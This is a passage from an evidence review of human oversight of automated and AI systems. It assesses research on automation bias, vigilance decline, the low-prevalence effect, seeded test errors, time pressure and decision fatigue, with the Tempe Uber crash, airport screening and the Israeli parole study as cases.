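An average can also hide people who react in opposite ways. In *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making* (Pearson and colleagues, 2026), people tried to tell real faces from synthetic ones using guidance labelled as coming from a human or an AI system. Those who viewed AI more favourably did worse when the guidance was labelled as AI, but not when it was labelled as human. Similarly, in the annotation experiment in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, participants with favourable views of AI corrected fewer of its mistakes. If enthusiasts defer too much and sceptics too little, the result of an experiment comparing these labels will depend on how many of each it recruits.

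Some professionals trust machines less than they should. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues found that giving radiologists AI predictions did not improve their performance on average, because they gave the predictions too little weight. This is compatible with the mammography study, since a radiologist can ignore many good predictions and still be misled by a persuasive bad one.

The claim that people defer more to machines than to people therefore gets the grade "mixed". When researchers do find extra deference to machines, it tends to be small, and much smaller than the effect of receiving wrong advice from either source.

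### Does being warned help?

The most direct test is a later experiment by Skitka and colleagues, *Automation Bias and Errors* (2000), which used a similar flight task. Participants who were trained about automation bias and the errors it leads to made fewer errors of commission than the others, but just as many errors of omission. So awareness can help, at least for a while and with one type of error. People who know that recommendations can be wrong have a reason to check each one, but they still don't know when to check a system that hasn't issued one.

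The spacecraft experiment by Bahner and colleagues, which the EDPS cites, gives similar evidence about silent failures. All the students were told that the aid could fail and that they should cross-check it. Of those who received only this warning, 80% missed the first fault that the aid failed to report, compared with 18% of those who had also experienced such failures in training. Because everyone was warned, the experiment cannot show how much the warning helped, and the miss rate might have been even higher without it. But it does show that errors can remain common after a warning, and that experiencing a few failures in training can make them much less common.

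Failure training did not solve the problem either, since it seemed to protect students only against the kind of failure they had practised with. The protection may also not last for months.

The mammography study began with ten correct suggestions in a row, the reverse of failure training. It had no comparison group, so it can't show whether this made the radiologists more trusting. But many employees learn a new system this way, on demonstration cases the vendor chose because the system handles them well.

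The West Point study also included a kind of warning, although Kahn and colleagues did not design it as one. They told participants in some cases that the source of the advice had been extensively tested, and in others that it was still being tested. This made almost no difference to members of the public, who changed their answers in 11.7% of cases when the source was well tested and 11.4% when it was still being tested. The cadets, however, changed theirs in 8.5% and 4.6% of cases respectively.

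Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign that the cadets' education, which includes the responsible use of AI, may have taught them to calibrate their trust. They also report that the cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of the easier trials, against 9.0% for the public. Another explanation is that the cadets were better at recognising aircraft. In the practice rounds they got 77% right, while the public got 52%, close to the 50% expected from guessing between two answers. Someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice, even from a source still being tested. The public also took part in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot, whereas the cadets took part in 2025. The researchers acknowledge they cannot prove that training made the difference.

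General knowledge about AI may not reliably protect people from over-relying on it. Horowitz and Kahn found that people with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice, those with a little more knowledge tended to over-rely on it, and this tendency levelled off among the most knowledgeable. In the Greek experiment, the extra deference to harsh AI grades appeared mainly among teachers who were younger, had postgraduate degrees or felt confident with technology, though the estimates overlap too much to be sure that the groups differ. Neither study randomly assigned people to learn about AI, so neither shows what a course would do, but they give a reason to doubt that an hour of general AI education makes someone a better reviewer.

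Megalokonomou drew a similar conclusion from the teacher experiment, telling Monash Business School, "It's not enough to just tell people AI can be wrong". The experiment did not include a warning, so this is an informed opinion rather than a tested result. The team is now developing training that shows teachers how and when their own judgement is likely to go wrong.

A proper test would also have to measure how often reviewers reject correct outputs, because a warning, like failure training, might only make them object more often. The cadets' reaction to the untested source may have been partly a general reluctance to change their answers. Because the researchers randomised whether the advice was right, that reluctance could have led cadets to reject good advice as well as bad.

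Laboratory evidence on whether awareness reduces automation bias is mixed, with some evidence that it reduces errors of commission and none that it reduces errors of omission. The kind of notice that a provider might put in a manual is also untested in oversight work. Nobody appears to have given such a notice to half of an organisation's reviewers and compared the two groups' hits and false alarms a few months later. The experiment would be cheap, and any large deployer could run it before December 2027.

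Article 14(4)(b) depends on the claim that warning people about automation bias reduces it. The well-replicated finding that wrong advice misleads people gives lawmakers a good reason to act, but it doesn't show that warnings work. Whether people defer more to machines than to colleagues hardly matters, because the Act's definition covers over-reliance on a system's output without comparing it to reliance on human advice.

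A provider that wanted to do more than the minimum could supply practice cases with the manual, including real examples of the system missing something and giving wrong answers with high confidence. Deployers could then have reviewers work through them before they start and again at intervals. The evidence for practice cases is thin, but better than the evidence for a paragraph in a manual. The preceding item, Article 14(4)(a), is arguably a stronger legal basis for this, because it requires that reviewers can properly understand the system's capacities and limitations and detect anomalies.

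## Watching for rare failures

On 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A safety driver sat at the wheel to monitor the automated system and take over if it failed. The driver had to notice that the system had not reacted to something, rather than resist a wrong recommendation. In Skitka's experiment, training about automation bias did not reduce how often people missed problems that the system had also missed.

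### The Tempe crash

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the crash and reported its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but Uber had not designed the software to account for pedestrians outside a crosswalk. It classified her at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle and "other". Each time the label changed, it discarded her earlier positions, so it never predicted her path correctly. The system recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to then delay braking for one second, to guard against false alarms and let the driver take over. An alert therefore sounded only about 0.2 seconds before the car hit her.

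The safety driver's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards where she had put it, once for 26.5 seconds. She looked down again 6 seconds before the impact and looked up about 1 second before it. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react, probably enough to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

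Two of Uber's decisions made such a lapse more dangerous. Until autumn 2017, each test car carried two people, one to watch the road and one to take notes on the system. Uber then gave both jobs to one person, which let it run more cars. It had also switched off Volvo's emergency braking during automated driving. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the crash, and the braking avoided the collision in 17 of them.

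A camera faced the driver, but supervisors rarely reviewed the recordings, usually only after someone reported a violation. Even so, they caught 18 drivers breaking the phone policy in less than a year. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had checked the recordings of this driver, who had completed the route 73 times in automated mode and had earned a reward for her performance.

The NTSB called her distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency", which means poor monitoring of an automated system, usually one that seldom fails. That may be right, but a single crash can't show it, because people also use their phones in cars they drive themselves. The length of her watch doesn't explain her behaviour either, because the video suggests she was already looking down at something before the car reached a public road.

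The crash shows the danger of relying on one person's constant attention and hardly ever checking it. It is weak evidence of how well a conscientious safety driver would have done. Experiments in which people are trying to watch provide better evidence of that.

### Detection falls during a long watch

In 1948 the psychologist Norman Mackworth published experiments in which people watched a pointer move around a dial in regular steps and reported the occasional double step. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025), a review of the research since then, recounts that people in these experiments detected fewer double steps after the first half hour. A half-hour break, a telephone call or feedback on performance reduced or eliminated the decline. Urging people to be especially attentive had no effect, which suggests that oversight measures that only tell reviewers to stay alert may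 not work.

This decline is called the vigilance decrement. Many laboratories have since found it with sounds as well as images, and Klein and Feltmate describe similar declines in rats and jumping spiders. The claim that people detect fewer rare signals as a long watch goes on deserves the grade "well replicated", although the size of the decline depends on the task.

Researchers disagree about whether people become worse at telling signals from everything else. Reviews in the 1970s concluded that they usually do not. But in 1995 Judi See and colleagues combined 42 studies published between 1980 and 1992, with 138 experimental conditions in total, and found that measured sensitivity fell in the vast majority of conditions, by 0.71 on average. That number isn't directly comparable to the effect sizes for priming, because they divided the change by a measure of variation that normally leaves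 out stable differences between people, which tends to make an effect look larger.

The decline also varied by task. For some tasks, it was close to zero when items appeared slowly and much larger when they appeared quickly. A person who approves automated decisions in quick succession may therefore be more prone to this decline than one who sees a case every few minutes.

### Sensitivity, criterion or attention

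In 2016 David Thomson, Derek Besner and Daniel Smilek argued that much of the apparent loss of sensitivity in modern experiments could be an artefact. People in these experiments raise very few false alarms. If they become more reluctant to respond, their hits fall but their false alarms can barely fall further, so the standard formula gives a lower value for sensitivity.

If a reviewer's true sensitivity stays at d′ = 4 for a whole shift but their criterion becomes stricter, their hit rate might fall from 82% to 61% and their false-alarm rate from one in 1,000 to one in 10,000. With 200 correct outputs in each half of the shift, a researcher would probably observe no false alarms in either. Because d′ cannot be calculated from a rate of zero, researchers often substitute half a false alarm, which gives a rate of 0.25% here. Measured d′ would then drop from 3.7 to 3.1, although the reviewer's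 ability had not changed.

Thomson and colleagues tested their argument by asking people to respond to words for four-legged animals. For one group, some of the non-target words named creatures without four legs, and these caused enough false alarms to measure. When the researchers compared responses to only these words and the targets, the criterion became stricter over time but sensitivity did not fall. Critics replied that the paper had theoretical and methodological problems. Klein and Feltmate agree with the critics that it ignored large parts of the literature, and they think it is unwarranted to reject sensitivity loss completely.

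People may also stop paying attention for a while because they look away or think about something else. In 2021 Jason McCarley and Yusuke Yamani separated these lapses from the other explanations by varying signal strength. Someone whose attention has lapsed misses even the most obvious signals. Someone with a stricter criterion still catches those but needs a stronger signal than before to respond, and someone who has lost sensitivity distinguishes less sharply between weak and strong signals. McCarley and Yamani found evidence of all three changes. But when other researchers applied the method to a large dataset from a different attention test, the apparent loss of sensitivity turned out to be lapses.

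The cause matters because each one calls for a different design:

- If reviewers lose sensitivity, someone has to relieve them, slow the stream of outputs or make errors easier to see.
- If their criterion becomes stricter, they may still notice that something is odd but decide not to object. Making objections easier should help, though it will also produce more false alarms.
- If their attention lapses, a clearer display is useless while nobody is looking at it. The system has to detect the lapse or require some action that a distracted person would fail to perform.

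To address lapses in attention after the Tempe crash, Uber installed cameras that alert the driver and send a report to a supervisor when the driver looks away from the road for several seconds. It also put a second person back in the car and limited time in the driver's seat to four hours per shift. NTSB concluded that the second person and the cameras began to address the problem, but it did not measure their effect. Such a camera would have caught the Tempe driver's behaviour early in the trip, but it would not catch someone who looks at the road while thinking about something else.

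The cause is still disputed, so the safest choice for a designer is a measure that works under more than one explanation. Breaks are a good candidate because they could restore both sensitivity and attention.

### People miss more errors when errors are rare

People may adopt a stricter criterion because they learn how rare signals are, rather than because they are tired. They may begin a watch expecting more signals than they get, then respond less often as their expectations fall. Klein and Feltmate describe an analysis of 30 studies that strongly supported this explanation. If it is right, some of the vigilance decrement is a response to rarity, an effect psychologists have also studied separately.

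In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to search images for a target. People missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did, as reported in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota, 2025). This increase is called the low-prevalence effect, and it can occur without a long watch or a brief signal. According to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, the signal soon disappears in most vigilance experiments, whereas in medical screening the image stays until the reader moves on. Reviewing loan decisions is more like medical screening, while supervising a car is more like a vigilance experiment.

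The effect also appears among professionals. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal work of a hospital's screening service over nine months, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. Six radiologists later read all 100 in a single session, so half of the cases they saw had cancer. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers during normal work and 12% in the session. The study was small and the session differed from normal work in other ways, but both settings used the same images, so the clinic's cancers were not simply harder to see. Wolfe's group has also found the effect in newly trained airport screeners.

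Some studies have found exceptions. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* (2013) found that participants missed rare targets no more often than common ones, perhaps because the task was easy. Fleck and Mitroff, in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007), found that people who see few targets respond faster, and that many of their misses disappear if they can correct a response. An "undo" button is therefore an easy precaution for reviewers who approve outputs quickly, but Wolfe's group later found that people still often missed some types of rare target when they could correct themselves.

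The best summary of the evidence is a meta-analysis by Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*. They combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each comparison was between a condition where 1% to 30% of images contained targets and one where about half did. When targets were rare, people adopted a much stricter criterion for reporting one (effect size 1.80), but their ability to tell targets from non-targets did not reliably change. The data did not show a smaller shift among professionals.

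The figure of 1.80 is probably too high. Smaller studies reported larger shifts, which is a typical sign of publication bias. Caruso and colleagues could also get usable data for fewer than half of the qualifying comparisons. They think real differences between the studies explain the pattern better than missing results do. Either way, an effect this large is unlikely to disappear, so the low-prevalence effect deserves the grade "well replicated".

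How this effect carries over to AI oversight depends partly on feedback. The shift was larger when people learned after every image whether they had been right, presumably because this taught them how rare targets were. In one experiment on spotting road hazards, the effect appeared only with feedback. Many reviewers of AI outputs never find out whether their decisions were correct, so laboratory results may overstate the problem for them.

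Without feedback, people can also err in the opposite direction. When they sort items into categories and one category becomes rare, they sometimes start to put items in it that they would previously have left out. A content moderator whose AI system has removed nearly all the abusive posts might begin to flag merely rude posts as abusive. Caruso and colleagues note that this reversal has appeared in classification tasks but not reliably in visual search, so the direction of the error may depend on whether a reviewer is looking for a hidden fault or judging a borderline case.

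### A better AI can lower the catch rate

Because the rarity of failures affects the criterion, improving an AI system can make its reviewer look worse. Reviewer C from the first section has a sensitivity of 2. When one output in ten was wrong and a miss was nine times as harmful as a false alarm, the midway criterion was best.

Suppose a new version of the AI gets only one output in a hundred wrong, while the reviewer's ability and the harms stay the same. Correct outputs now outnumber wrong ones by 99 to 1, so the best criterion is now to object only when the evidence is at least 99/9 = 11 times as likely to come from a wrong output as from a correct one. Over 10,000 outputs, the results are as follows.

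| | Old AI | New AI |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs | 1,000 | 100 |
| Errors caught | 841 | 42 |
| Errors not caught | 159 | 58 |
| Catch rate | 84% | 42% |
| False alarms | 1,428 | 138 |

The catch rate halves, but uncaught errors fall by almost two thirds and false alarms by about 90%. With the old criterion, the reviewer would catch 42 more errors but raise about 1,430 more false alarms, which would do more harm in total under these assumptions, so the lower catch rate is not due to carelessness.

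The same arithmetic applies to Wolfe's experiment. If half of 10,000 images contain a target, a 7% miss rate leaves 350 targets unfound, whereas if only 1% contain one, a 30% miss rate leaves 30.

A better AI does not always produce this result. If the error rate falls only from 10% to 8%, and reviewers relax and catch less than about 80% of the errors, more errors get through than before. The remaining errors may also be harder to recognise or more serious. A self-driving car that fails only when a pedestrian is in an unexpected place makes few errors, but they can kill someone.

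The reviewer also catches errors less often, about one for every 240 outputs checked with the new AI, compared with one for every 12 with the old one. An organisation might then do better to direct the reviewer to the outputs most likely to be wrong, if it can reliably identify them.

### Shorter watches and rotation

Airports provide some of the best field evidence on shorter watches. Under European rules, screeners can inspect X-ray images continuously for up to 20 minutes before they must take a 10-minute break or move to another task. According to *Time on task and task load in visual inspection* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2023), this limit probably comes from vigilance experiments and is not based on research on X-ray screening.

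In an earlier simulation, Buser, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2020) had professional screeners inspect images for 60 minutes, either continuously or with a ten-minute break after every 20 minutes. Performance did not decline in either group. Those who worked without breaks reported more distress, which is a reason to give people breaks even if breaks don't help them catch more.

The 2023 study tested longer screening sessions at a working airport over four months. One group of 22 screeners could inspect bags for up to 60 minutes at a time, while 19 others kept to the usual 20. In the first group, the hit rate stayed stable when the workload was low or average. When the workload was high, screeners sped up and missed more targets as the session went on. Buser and colleagues suggest that regulators consider allowing sessions of 30 or 40 minutes.

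The data support 30-minute sessions better than 60-minute ones. Screeners in the first group could stop whenever they felt tired, and their sessions averaged only 35 minutes. The data from later minutes therefore come disproportionately from sessions in which people still felt fresh. Results might be worse if everyone had to continue for an hour.

An earlier airport study by Meuter and Lacherez, which covered sessions of up to 30 minutes, also found that performance declined only under pressure. When screeners inspected more than 5.4 images a minute, their hit rate fell from 94% to 92% after 20 minutes and 87% after 30, so the share of missed threats roughly doubled. At a slower pace, the hit rate stayed stable. The field evidence on short monitoring sessions is therefore mixed, and a time limit that ignores the pace of work will be too strict for some reviewers and too lax for others.

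The evidence for rotation is weaker still. The EDPS checklist recommends it and airports practise it, but a screener who leaves the X-ray machine may either rest or do another job. These airport studies do not separate the two, so they cannot show whether changing tasks works as well as resting. In one laboratory vigilance experiment, however, a 30-second interruption every five minutes markedly reduced the decline in detection, which suggests that people may not need a long rest to recover their attention.

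Rotation is therefore a reasonable remedy for lapses if the new task is really different. Moving a reviewer from one stream of nearly perfect AI outputs to another might not help much. Rotation also doesn't make errors more common, so a fresh reviewer who knows they are rare will still tend to miss them. In a car or a control room, the person taking over also needs time to understand the situation.

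### Fictional threats in airport X-rays

Airports also use threat image projection to make threats less rare, give screeners feedback and measure their performance. The system inserts a pre-recorded X-ray image of a weapon or bomb into the image of a real passenger's bag. When the screener presses the button for a suspected threat, the system reveals whether the threat was fictional. If it was, the screener checks the bag again without it. The evidence that this also prevents complacency, as the EDPS claims, is weaker.

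The field evidence is strongest for using seeded errors to measure a reviewer's catch rate. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed about 1.2 million fictional threats shown to 728 screeners at a European airport (*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, 2025). Screeners' scores on the fictional threats predicted how well they did in covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through the checkpoint. The study doesn't show that the fictional threats made anyone better at finding real ones, because all the screeners saw them. Testing that would require comparing covert-test results with and without the fictional threats.

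Laboratory research offers indirect support. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways to reduce the low-prevalence effect, including making people respond more slowly and having them search in pairs. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that only one increased detection. In that method, people searched for rare targets without feedback, interrupted by short bursts in which targets were common and they received feedback. It also increased false alarms, as one would expect if people had become more willing to report a target rather than better at searching.

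Airports instead spread fictional threats thinly, usually over 1% to 4% of bags, and the airport in the 2025 study used 2.9%. Most of the experiments that Caruso and colleagues counted as low-prevalence had targets in 2% to 5% of images, and participants still adopted a strict criterion. Raising the rate from almost zero to 3% may help, but it leaves screeners in the range where researchers have repeatedly found the problem. Short practice sessions with many errors might work better for reviewers of AI systems, but this would need testing on the job.

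Inserted cases also take staff time that could be used in other ways. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, adding test cases to a breast-screening task did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen the images.

The projected images can also look unrealistic. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) had 51 screeners rate 600 of these images from their own airport. About a third looked wrong. Some showed a threat passing through another object, and others put it where no attacker would hide it, such as a gun on top of a small purse. The problem affected 65% of the images with the threat among loose items in a tray, but only 8% of those with the threat in a bag. Screeners could learn to spot the flaws in the projection instead of the weapons.

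Seeded errors in AI oversight carry the same risk. If a benefits agency inserts refusals with obvious mistakes, such as an applicant born in the future, its reviewers may become good at finding only those. It would be better to use real errors that the same system made in the past. The agency would also need to withdraw every seeded refusal automatically, as airports do with fictional threats, so that no applicant receives one that a reviewer missed.

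## Review time, workload limits and breaks

Reviewers also need enough time for each case. The EDPS checklist has three items on this: a maximum workload per shift, no other tasks during oversight, and cool-down periods. Each depends on a different premise. A workload limit works if people make more mistakes when they have less time per case, and a ban on other tasks works if divided attention makes them miss errors. Cool-down periods work if a pause restores declining judgement, but that premise has much weaker support than the other two.

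### Speed and accuracy

People usually make more mistakes when they decide faster. Psychologists have measured this trade-off since the nineteenth century, and the usual explanation is that gathering evidence takes time. A caseworker checking a proposed refusal of a benefit might look at the income record, then the dates, then the applicant's letter. Each is an imperfect guide to whether the refusal is wrong, and a hurried caseworker sees fewer of them before deciding.

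If the pieces of evidence are independent and equally informative, sensitivity (d′) grows with the square root of their number, so four times as much evidence doubles it. If a reviewer has d′ = 1 with one minute per case, like reviewer A in the first section, and can gather four times as much evidence in four minutes, the extra time raises d′ to 2, like reviewer C's. Among 1,000 outputs with 100 errors, the reviewer would then catch 84 errors instead of 69 and raise 143 false alarms instead of 278. In real work the gains would probably fade sooner, because later evidence often repeats what the reviewer already knows.

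Workload limits can let more errors through. With the same numbers, the fast reviewer checks all 1,000 outputs in 1,000 minutes and catches 69 errors. The slow one checks only 250, which contain about 25 errors, and catches 21. If the other 750 outputs take effect unchecked, the limit improves each review and prevents about 240 false alarms, but lets 48 more errors through. To benefit fully, the organisation has to hire more reviewers, hold back the unchecked outputs or choose well which ones to check. The EDPS checklist doesn't mention what should happen to the cases above the limit.

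The trade-off between speed and accuracy is well replicated. It also fits the airport studies, in which screeners missed more threats as a session went on, but only when they worked fast. These findings don't show how many minutes a loan file or a medical scan needs, so an agency would have to measure that on the job.

### Pathologists with a ten-second countdown

Time pressure might also make people rely more on an AI system. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 28 pathology experts, about half of whom had more than 15 years of experience. Each expert estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, then did it again at least two weeks later with an AI system's estimate on the screen. Half of the images in each round came with a ten-second countdown. The system was real, and its estimates were accurate for about half of the images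 and substantially wrong for the rest.

The researchers counted an estimate as correct if it was on the right side of 25%, the share of tumour cells that direct DNA sequencing requires. In 38 of the 560 estimates made with AI, or about 7%, an expert who had been right without AI ended up on the wrong side, as did the system. The percentage would be higher if it were calculated only from estimates that were right at first. In 29 other cases, the system's advice moved an expert from the wrong side to the right one.

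The harmful reversals were equally common with and without the countdown, at 19 in 280 estimates in each condition. But the estimates in those cases were off by an average of 27.8 percentage points with the countdown, compared with 19.4 without it. Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure made automation bias more severe but not more frequent.

The data are too limited to support either half of that conclusion with confidence. The errors varied widely and there were only 19 cases per condition, so the 8.4-point gap has a standard error of about 6 points and could easily be due to chance. The equal counts don't rule out a real rise from, say, 7% to 10%. The experts also never repeated the task without AI, so some reversals may have occurred just because people are often inconsistent when they estimate the same thing twice.

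Across the full set of estimates, the experts' average reliance on the advice rose from 0.49 to 0.55 under the countdown, on a scale from 0 (ignoring the advice) to 1 (adopting it completely). The increase was statistically significant. Their average errors, in percentage points, were as follows.

| | No countdown | Countdown |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 13.6 | 15.3 |
| With AI | 11.7 | 12.2 |

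The experts did better with AI in both conditions, so relying on it more under the countdown was not necessarily a mistake. Someone with ten seconds has less evidence of their own, and so has good reason to give more weight to useful advice. But a hurried person is also less able to notice when that advice is badly wrong.

The claim that time pressure increases reliance on automation gets the grade "mixed", because Rosbach and colleagues cite one earlier experiment that found an increase and another that found a decrease. The case for workload limits doesn't depend on this claim, because hurried people make more mistakes even without AI.

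The experiment also differs from real workloads. *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper on the same data, points out that pathologists normally face a certain volume of specimens rather than a countdown for each one. They can spend ten minutes on a difficult specimen and one minute on an easy one. A fixed time per case would remove this freedom, which a limit on cases per shift preserves.

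### Urgent decisions in the FDA guidance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, does not treat a doctor's review as a sufficient safeguard when a decision is too urgent for careful review. A 2016 law exempts software that advises health professionals from device regulation if it meets four criteria. The fourth is that the professional must be able to review the basis for a recommendation independently instead of relying primarily on the software.

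Under FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), software for critical, time-sensitive decisions fails the fourth criterion because a health professional is "unlikely to have sufficient time" to review the basis for its advice. Such software therefore remains a medical device, subject to the agency's oversight. For example, the agency regulates a program that predicts a heart attack or similar event within 24 hours, but a program that estimates a patient's long-term risk of heart disease can avoid device regulation.

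The agency revised this guidance on 6 January 2026 and reissued it on 29 January. The previous version, from 2022, also considered urgency under the third criterion, which asks whether software supports a professional's judgement or replaces it. In a presentation for the FDA, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, Faruq and Deoras (2026) explain that the revision removed urgency from the third criterion but kept it under the fourth. Since software has to meet all four criteria to be exempt, software for urgent uses is still not exempt.

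The boundary is unclear, though. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), a law firm's analysis, notes that the FDA still does not define "time-critical". One FDA example of time-critical software predicts hospital admissions for heart failure, partly from daily heart rate and blood pressure. A doctor might have days to respond to such a prediction.

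Faruq and Deoras justify the rule by saying that automation bias increases in urgent situations, because people lack the time to consider other information. The evidence for this is mixed, so their claim is too strong. But the rule only requires that people cannot check advice properly in too little time, and the trade-off between speed and accuracy supports that well. The same reasoning applies outside medicine. If a bank's fraud system has to block payments within a second, the bank should test the system more strictly instead of adding a reviewer who cannot keep up.

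### Time pressure and cooperation

A different claim about time pressure has failed to replicate. In 2012, David Rand, Joshua Greene and Martin Nowak reported that people who had to decide quickly gave more money to a common pool than people who had to wait. They argued that people's first impulse is to cooperate and that reflection makes them more selfish. If that were true, giving reviewers more time might make them less considerate towards the people their decisions affect.

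In 2017, 21 laboratories repeated one of the experiments. Participants told to decide within ten seconds gave about the same share of their money as those told to wait (0.4 percentage points less). But about two thirds of the hurried group missed the deadline. When the researchers left out everyone who broke the time rules, as the original analysis did, the hurried group appeared to give 10.4 points more. People who answer within ten seconds may differ from slower people in other ways, such as finding the game easier to understand, so leaving out the slow ones makes the comparison unfair.

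The claim that time pressure makes people more cooperative therefore gets the grade "failed". This doesn't affect the case for workload limits, which depends on how haste affects accuracy.

### One task at a time

The evidence supports the checklist's ban on other tasks during oversight. In a 1993 experiment by Raja Parasuraman and colleagues, people operated two parts of a flight simulator by hand while an automated system looked after the engines. They missed many of the system's failures if it had previously been reliable. They caught nearly all of the failures when monitoring was their only task. Uber increased this risk by having one person both watch the road and take notes.

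However, giving reviewers only one task does not guarantee careful review. Rosbach and colleagues note that researchers have mostly linked automation bias to multitasking, but that it also occurs when people have a single task, possibly because the output is hard to verify.

An institution can follow both the ban and the advice to rotate reviewers across tasks, because rotation means doing tasks one after another.

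### Ego depletion from 1998 to 2021

The theory of ego depletion would give cool-down periods a simple justification. In 1998, Roy Baumeister and colleagues put hungry students in a room that smelled of fresh chocolate cookies. Some could eat sweets, while others had to eat radishes and leave the sweets alone. All of them then worked on an unsolvable puzzle. The students who ate radishes gave up after about 8 minutes, and those who ate sweets after about 19. Baumeister argued that resisting the sweets had used up a limited supply of self-control.

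Researchers later extended the idea to decisions. If each difficult decision uses up some of the same supply, people should increasingly choose the easiest option until they rest, a pattern called decision fatigue. For a reviewer, the easiest option would often be to approve the system's output.

At first the evidence looked strong. A 2010 meta-analysis of 198 tests found an average effect of d = 0.62. But after correcting for publication bias, other researchers got estimates between −0.10 and 0.25, as Glöckner (2016), in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited*, reports. Three large tests followed:

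- In 2016, a multi-lab replication led by Martin Hagger and Nikos Chatzisarantis, with 23 laboratories and 2,142 participants, found d = 0.04, which was not significant.
- In 2021, Kathleen Vohs and colleagues found d = 0.06 in 36 laboratories with 3,531 participants, also not significant.
- The same year, Junhua Dang and colleagues found a significant effect of d = 0.10 in 12 laboratories with 1,775 participants.

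Baumeister and Vohs objected that the task in the 2016 test was a poor way to deplete self-control. That explanation is less convincing for the 2021 test, which Vohs led and which used two other procedures. Even the largest of the three results, d = 0.10, is tiny. It means that a randomly chosen "depleted" person would do worse than a randomly chosen rested one about 53% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

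Ego depletion therefore gets the grade "failed". However, the tasks in these experiments lasted minutes rather than the hours of a reviewer's shift. A full day of work might still affect decisions, so field studies are more relevant to cool-down periods.

### The Israeli parole study

The most famous field study seemed to show that breaks have a very large effect. In 2011, Shai Danziger, Jonathan Levav and Liora Avnaim-Pesso published an analysis of 1,112 rulings by eight Israeli judges, mostly on requests for parole. Two food breaks divided each day into three sessions. At the start of a session, the judges ruled in the prisoner's favour about 65% of the time. The rate fell to nearly zero by the end of the session and returned to about 65% after a break.

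The researchers cautiously suggested that repeated decisions had depleted the judges and led them to choose the easier option of refusing. Refusals took 5.2 minutes on average, compared with 7.4 for favourable rulings, and their written explanations were about half as long.

The size of the effect is a reason for doubt. Glöckner calculates that a drop from 65% to 5% corresponds to d = 1.96, many times larger than any plausible laboratory estimate of ego depletion. The psychologist Daniel Lakens argued that if hunger affected people this strongly, society would fall into minor chaos every day just before lunch. Other explanations are therefore worth checking, though the size of the effect doesn't prove that something else caused the pattern.

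The cases did not come in random order. Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard interviewed people involved in the hearings and learned that the judges tried to finish all the cases from one prison before a break. Prisoners without a lawyer usually came last in each session. In data that Weinshall-Margel and Shapard analysed, those prisoners succeeded 15% of the time, compared with 35% for prisoners with a lawyer. Lawyers with several clients may also have presented their strongest cases first.

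Danziger and colleagues replied that case order and breaks still predicted the rulings after they accounted for legal representation, but they did not report how much smaller the effect became. Representation alone could not explain the whole effect. Even if every session had started with represented prisoners and ended with unrepresented ones, the success rate would have fallen from 35% to 15%, far less than the observed drop.

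Glöckner found another explanation by simulating a judge who never gets tired. He generated 10,000 cases in random order, 36% of which deserved a favourable ruling, and gave favourable cases longer hearings on average, as in the real data. Each session lasted up to 60 minutes. The judge could roughly estimate how long the next case would take, perhaps from the thickness of the file, and left it until after the break if it seemed too long for the time left.

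With five minutes left, 12% of the favourable cases were short enough to fit, compared with 46% of the unfavourable ones. Favourable cases would then make up 0.36 × 0.12 / (0.36 × 0.12 + 0.64 × 0.46), or about 13%, of the cases the judge could still hear before the break. The longer favourable cases moved to the start of the next session and raised the favourable rate there. The rate therefore fell steeply within each session, even though the simulated judge's way of deciding cases never changed.

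Danziger and colleagues said that the judges did not know the details of upcoming cases. Glöckner therefore also simulated a judge without this knowledge, who stopped after the first case that ran over the limit. The original analysis had excluded the last 5% of cases in each session, which were disproportionately long and favourable. Excluding them, together with a slight tendency for similar rulings to follow each other, was enough to create a drop of about 15 percentage points.

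Glöckner estimates that time management could account for a drop of 15 to 45 points, depending on how much the judges knew in advance. Time management does not easily explain why the favourable rate was already so high at the start of the day. Case order may explain some of the rest, and tiredness may also have contributed, but other researchers could not get the original data to check.

### Bail hearings and a nurse phone line

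Two later studies used much more data. *Pretrial release judgments and decision fatigue* (Shroff and Vamvourellis, 2022) examined 96,318 hearings in a large US city, where 41 judges decided whether to release defendants before trial without conditions such as bail. The release rate fell by almost 20 percentage points between 9 and 11 a.m., mostly because the cases differed. After adjusting for criminal record, charge, type of lawyer and other factors, the researchers found that the rate fell by about 6 points from 10 a.m. to 1 p.m., and by a similar amount from 6 p.m. to the dinner break.

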